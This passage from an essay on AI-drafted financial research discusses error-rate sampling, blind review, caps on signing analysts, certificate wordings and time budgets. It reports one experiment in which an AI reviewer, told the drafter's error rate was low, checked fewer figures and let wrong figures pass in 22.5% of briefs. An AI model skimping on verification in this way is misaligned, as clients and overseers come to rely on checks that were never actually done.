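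Agudo and colleagues cite a case from Catalonia, where officials disagreed only 3.2% of the time with a program that assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending. Only 18% of the prisoners it classed as high risk went on to reoffend. Those who did not reoffend were not necessarily misclassified, since a high risk is not a certainty, but such a low rate of disagreement needs explaining. Because such counts are ambiguous, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside them.

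Sampling works better for judging a system or a department than for judging a single analyst. Lijo (2026) notes in *Counting the Bandages* that showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below *q* takes about 3/*q* checked drafts, all without an error. For a rate of 1%, that is about 300 drafts, more than a year's work for an analyst who signs one report a day. Planting errors in drafts would be a faster way to judge one analyst.

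Re-checking is expensive, and a firm could evade it by choosing the sample itself or having software do the re-checking. Lijo tested an AI reviewer on short briefs that another AI had drafted from company filings. When the prompt gave the drafter's error rate as a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when the prompt gave the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

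A second reviewer who has not seen the draft's conclusion can test the judgment as well as the figures. This reviewer proposes a rating from the filings and the forecast's inputs, without seeing the draft's rating, its price target or the prose arguing for them. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) supports withholding the conclusion. People who saw a suggested number before the background information gave estimates closer to that number, on average, than people who saw it afterwards. The first group's estimates were about half as far from the number as the true value was, and the second group's were about two-thirds as far. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) applies the same idea to AI-assisted social science by having researchers approve the method before seeing the results, but it did not measure how those researchers behaved.

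Blind review takes much of the time that a new analysis would, so a firm might reserve it for first reports on a company and changes of rating. Keeping the reviewer blind is also hard when the firm's existing rating is public. One disagreement proves little, since competent analysts often differ, but if blind reviewers rarely reach the published rating over many reports, the firm should find out why. Agreement means less if the reviewer consulted an AI system similar to the one that drafted the report.

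### Limits on how much one person may sign

All these procedures take time, and an analyst with too many reports will skip or fake them. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites research in which people relied more heavily on an AI's answer when they had less time to decide. Limiting the number of reports an analyst may sign addresses this lack of time directly.

China's securities association has drafted such a limit for sponsor representatives, the people at securities firms who sign for companies' share offerings. According to 证券日报's *中证协拟出新规 规范保荐代表人执业行为* (2026), the draft code of October 2026 bans "signing without sponsoring", which means signing without doing the work. The association was still consulting firms on the draft.

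Firms would have to manage representatives' workloads and cap the number of projects each person handles at once (东方财富网, *券商投行不得过度包装、炒作“明星保代”*, 2026). Representatives could not sign unless they had taken a real part in the due diligence (the investigation of the company) and carefully checked the major risks (陈, *十大要点读懂保代新规*, 2026). The ban on letting AI output replace professional judgment would also apply to their own investigation, and they would have to review AI output more closely. They would also have to attend key internal meetings in person. After handing a project to someone else, they would remain liable for the period when they worked on it.

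The attendance rule is the easiest to test, because colleagues can testify about who was in the room. Compliance with the cap is easy to check by counting, but firms could easily evade it. Each firm would set its own cap and could choose a high number, or it could spread the signatures among people who do little of the work. To reduce the incentive for evasion, the draft would forbid firms to assess representatives solely on the number of projects or the revenue they bring in.

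A cap on simultaneous projects suits share offerings, which take months, better than research notes, which an analyst may finish in a day. A weekly limit on notes, based on how long a proper review takes, would make more sense for research. Firms would probably have to publish fewer notes or hire more analysts.

### Three ways to word the certificate

The wording of the certificate determines which of these records could prove it false. The three versions below are illustrations.

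| Wording | What a regulator could prove false | What would remain hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| "These are my views." | The claim of belief, from private remarks or signs that the analyst never read the report | That an analyst who read the report had no view of it |
| "These are my views and I checked their basis as follows." | The claim of belief, and each listed check | Whether the checks were good enough |
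| "An AI system drafted this and I verified the listed parts." | The account of who drafted the report, and each listed check | Whether anybody believes the recommendation |

Under the first wording, Ben's certificate is almost certainly false, but to prove that, a regulator would need evidence of his state of mind or of what he read. Under the second, he has to say what he checked. If he writes that he compared the loan terms with the company's latest filing, and the records show that he never opened it, the regulator can charge him with making a false statement about his actions. Clara could honestly list only that she read the draft, which would show her clients how little she had checked.

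The third wording discloses the most about AI, but Anna, who privately tells clients to avoid the share, could still sign it truthfully after checking every listed figure. So could an analyst in Blodget's position. The wording also lacks the statement of personal views that Regulation AC requires, so a firm could add it to the present certificate but not replace the certificate with it.

The second wording, with a note on what the AI drafted, would keep the promise about belief and add claims that an outsider can check. The listed checks would need to be specific, because "I compared the debt figures with the company's latest annual report" is easier to disprove than "I reviewed public filings."

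### A time budget for one report

Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, leaving both errors for somebody else to deal with. The second analyst does better if only time is measured.

Suppose the twelve-page report on the food company makes 200 factual claims and would take 600 minutes by hand. All the times here are illustrative.

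| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the latest filing, then record a rating and reasons | 60 |
| Instruct the system and wait | 15 |
| Read the draft | 30 |
| Trace 200 claims at 30 seconds each | 100 |
| Test the forecast and the valuation | 90 |
| Correct the draft | 30 |
| Write the reasons for agreeing and what would change the rating | 15 |
| Blind review of one report in ten, at 180 minutes each | 18 |
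| Re-check of one report in twenty, at 240 minutes each | 12 |
| **Total** | **370** |

The firm saves 230 minutes, or 38%. Everything except tracing takes 270 minutes, so the saving disappears if tracing the 200 claims takes 330 minutes, or 99 seconds per claim. If the draft has no links and the analyst needs two minutes to find each source, the total rises to 670 minutes, which is longer than writing the report by hand. With the links, the firm could blind-review every report and still save 68 minutes, but re-checking every report as well would bring the total to 760 minutes.

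An analyst who only instructs the system, reads the draft and signs needs 45 minutes, which saves another 325 minutes. Suppose skipping the checks lets a serious error into 20 more reports in every 100. By Lijo's method, the break-even point is 325 ÷ 0.2, or 1,625 minutes per error, so skipping the checks saves time overall only if a serious error takes less than about 27 hours to put right. Clients bear much of that burden, so a firm that counts only its own hours will check too little.

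A better system would eventually justify less checking. In Lijo's model, checking stops being worthwhile when the share of faulty drafts falls below κ/(*c* − *R*), where κ is the average time needed to find an error, *R* is the time needed to repair it before publication and *c* is the loss, in equivalent time, if it is published. If κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 minutes and *c* is 600 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%. A firm would need 352 checked drafts without an error to show that its system had reached that threshold. The model assumes at most one important error per draft, so it fits a short brief better than a twelve-page report.

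The budget also limits how many reports an analyst can sign. The analyst's own steps take 340 minutes per report, so an analyst who does nothing else can complete about seven in a 40-hour week. If an analyst at this firm signs 20 comparable reports a week, an examiner can tell from the dates alone that the analyst did not follow the procedures.

### Staged records and discounted research

Firms and analysts could fake any one of these records. Faking a whole set is harder, because the first rating, the sources, the edits and the analyst's answers to a supervisor all have to be consistent. Tests whose answers the analyst cannot know in advance, such as planted errors and blind reviews, are the hardest to fake. Inventing a check is also a lie, which is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding of the duty than signing without thinking.

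Detailed certificates could also make analysts less candid. An analyst may stop asking an AI for the best case against a share if a regulator could later present the prompt as proof that the analyst didn't believe the published view. Regulators could reduce this fear by stating that a recorded doubt is not enough for a charge if the analyst also recorded how it was resolved. The certificates would also add hours of work. The extra hours per reader would be highest for small companies that few clients follow, and a firm might stop covering them. A shorter list of checks for brief updates would help, as long as the certificate showed that the shorter list was used.

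Finally, readers may discount sound work once they learn that an AI drafted it. A bare label makes this more likely, because David's report, for which he rebuilt the forecast, would carry the same label as Ben's, which Ben never read. A list of checks lets readers trust David's more. But if only careful firms disclose, they may lose clients to firms that say nothing, so disclosure would have to be compulsory. Regulators could first show investors the same report with no label, with a bare label and with a list of checks, and see whether the list restores their confidence only when the checks are good.
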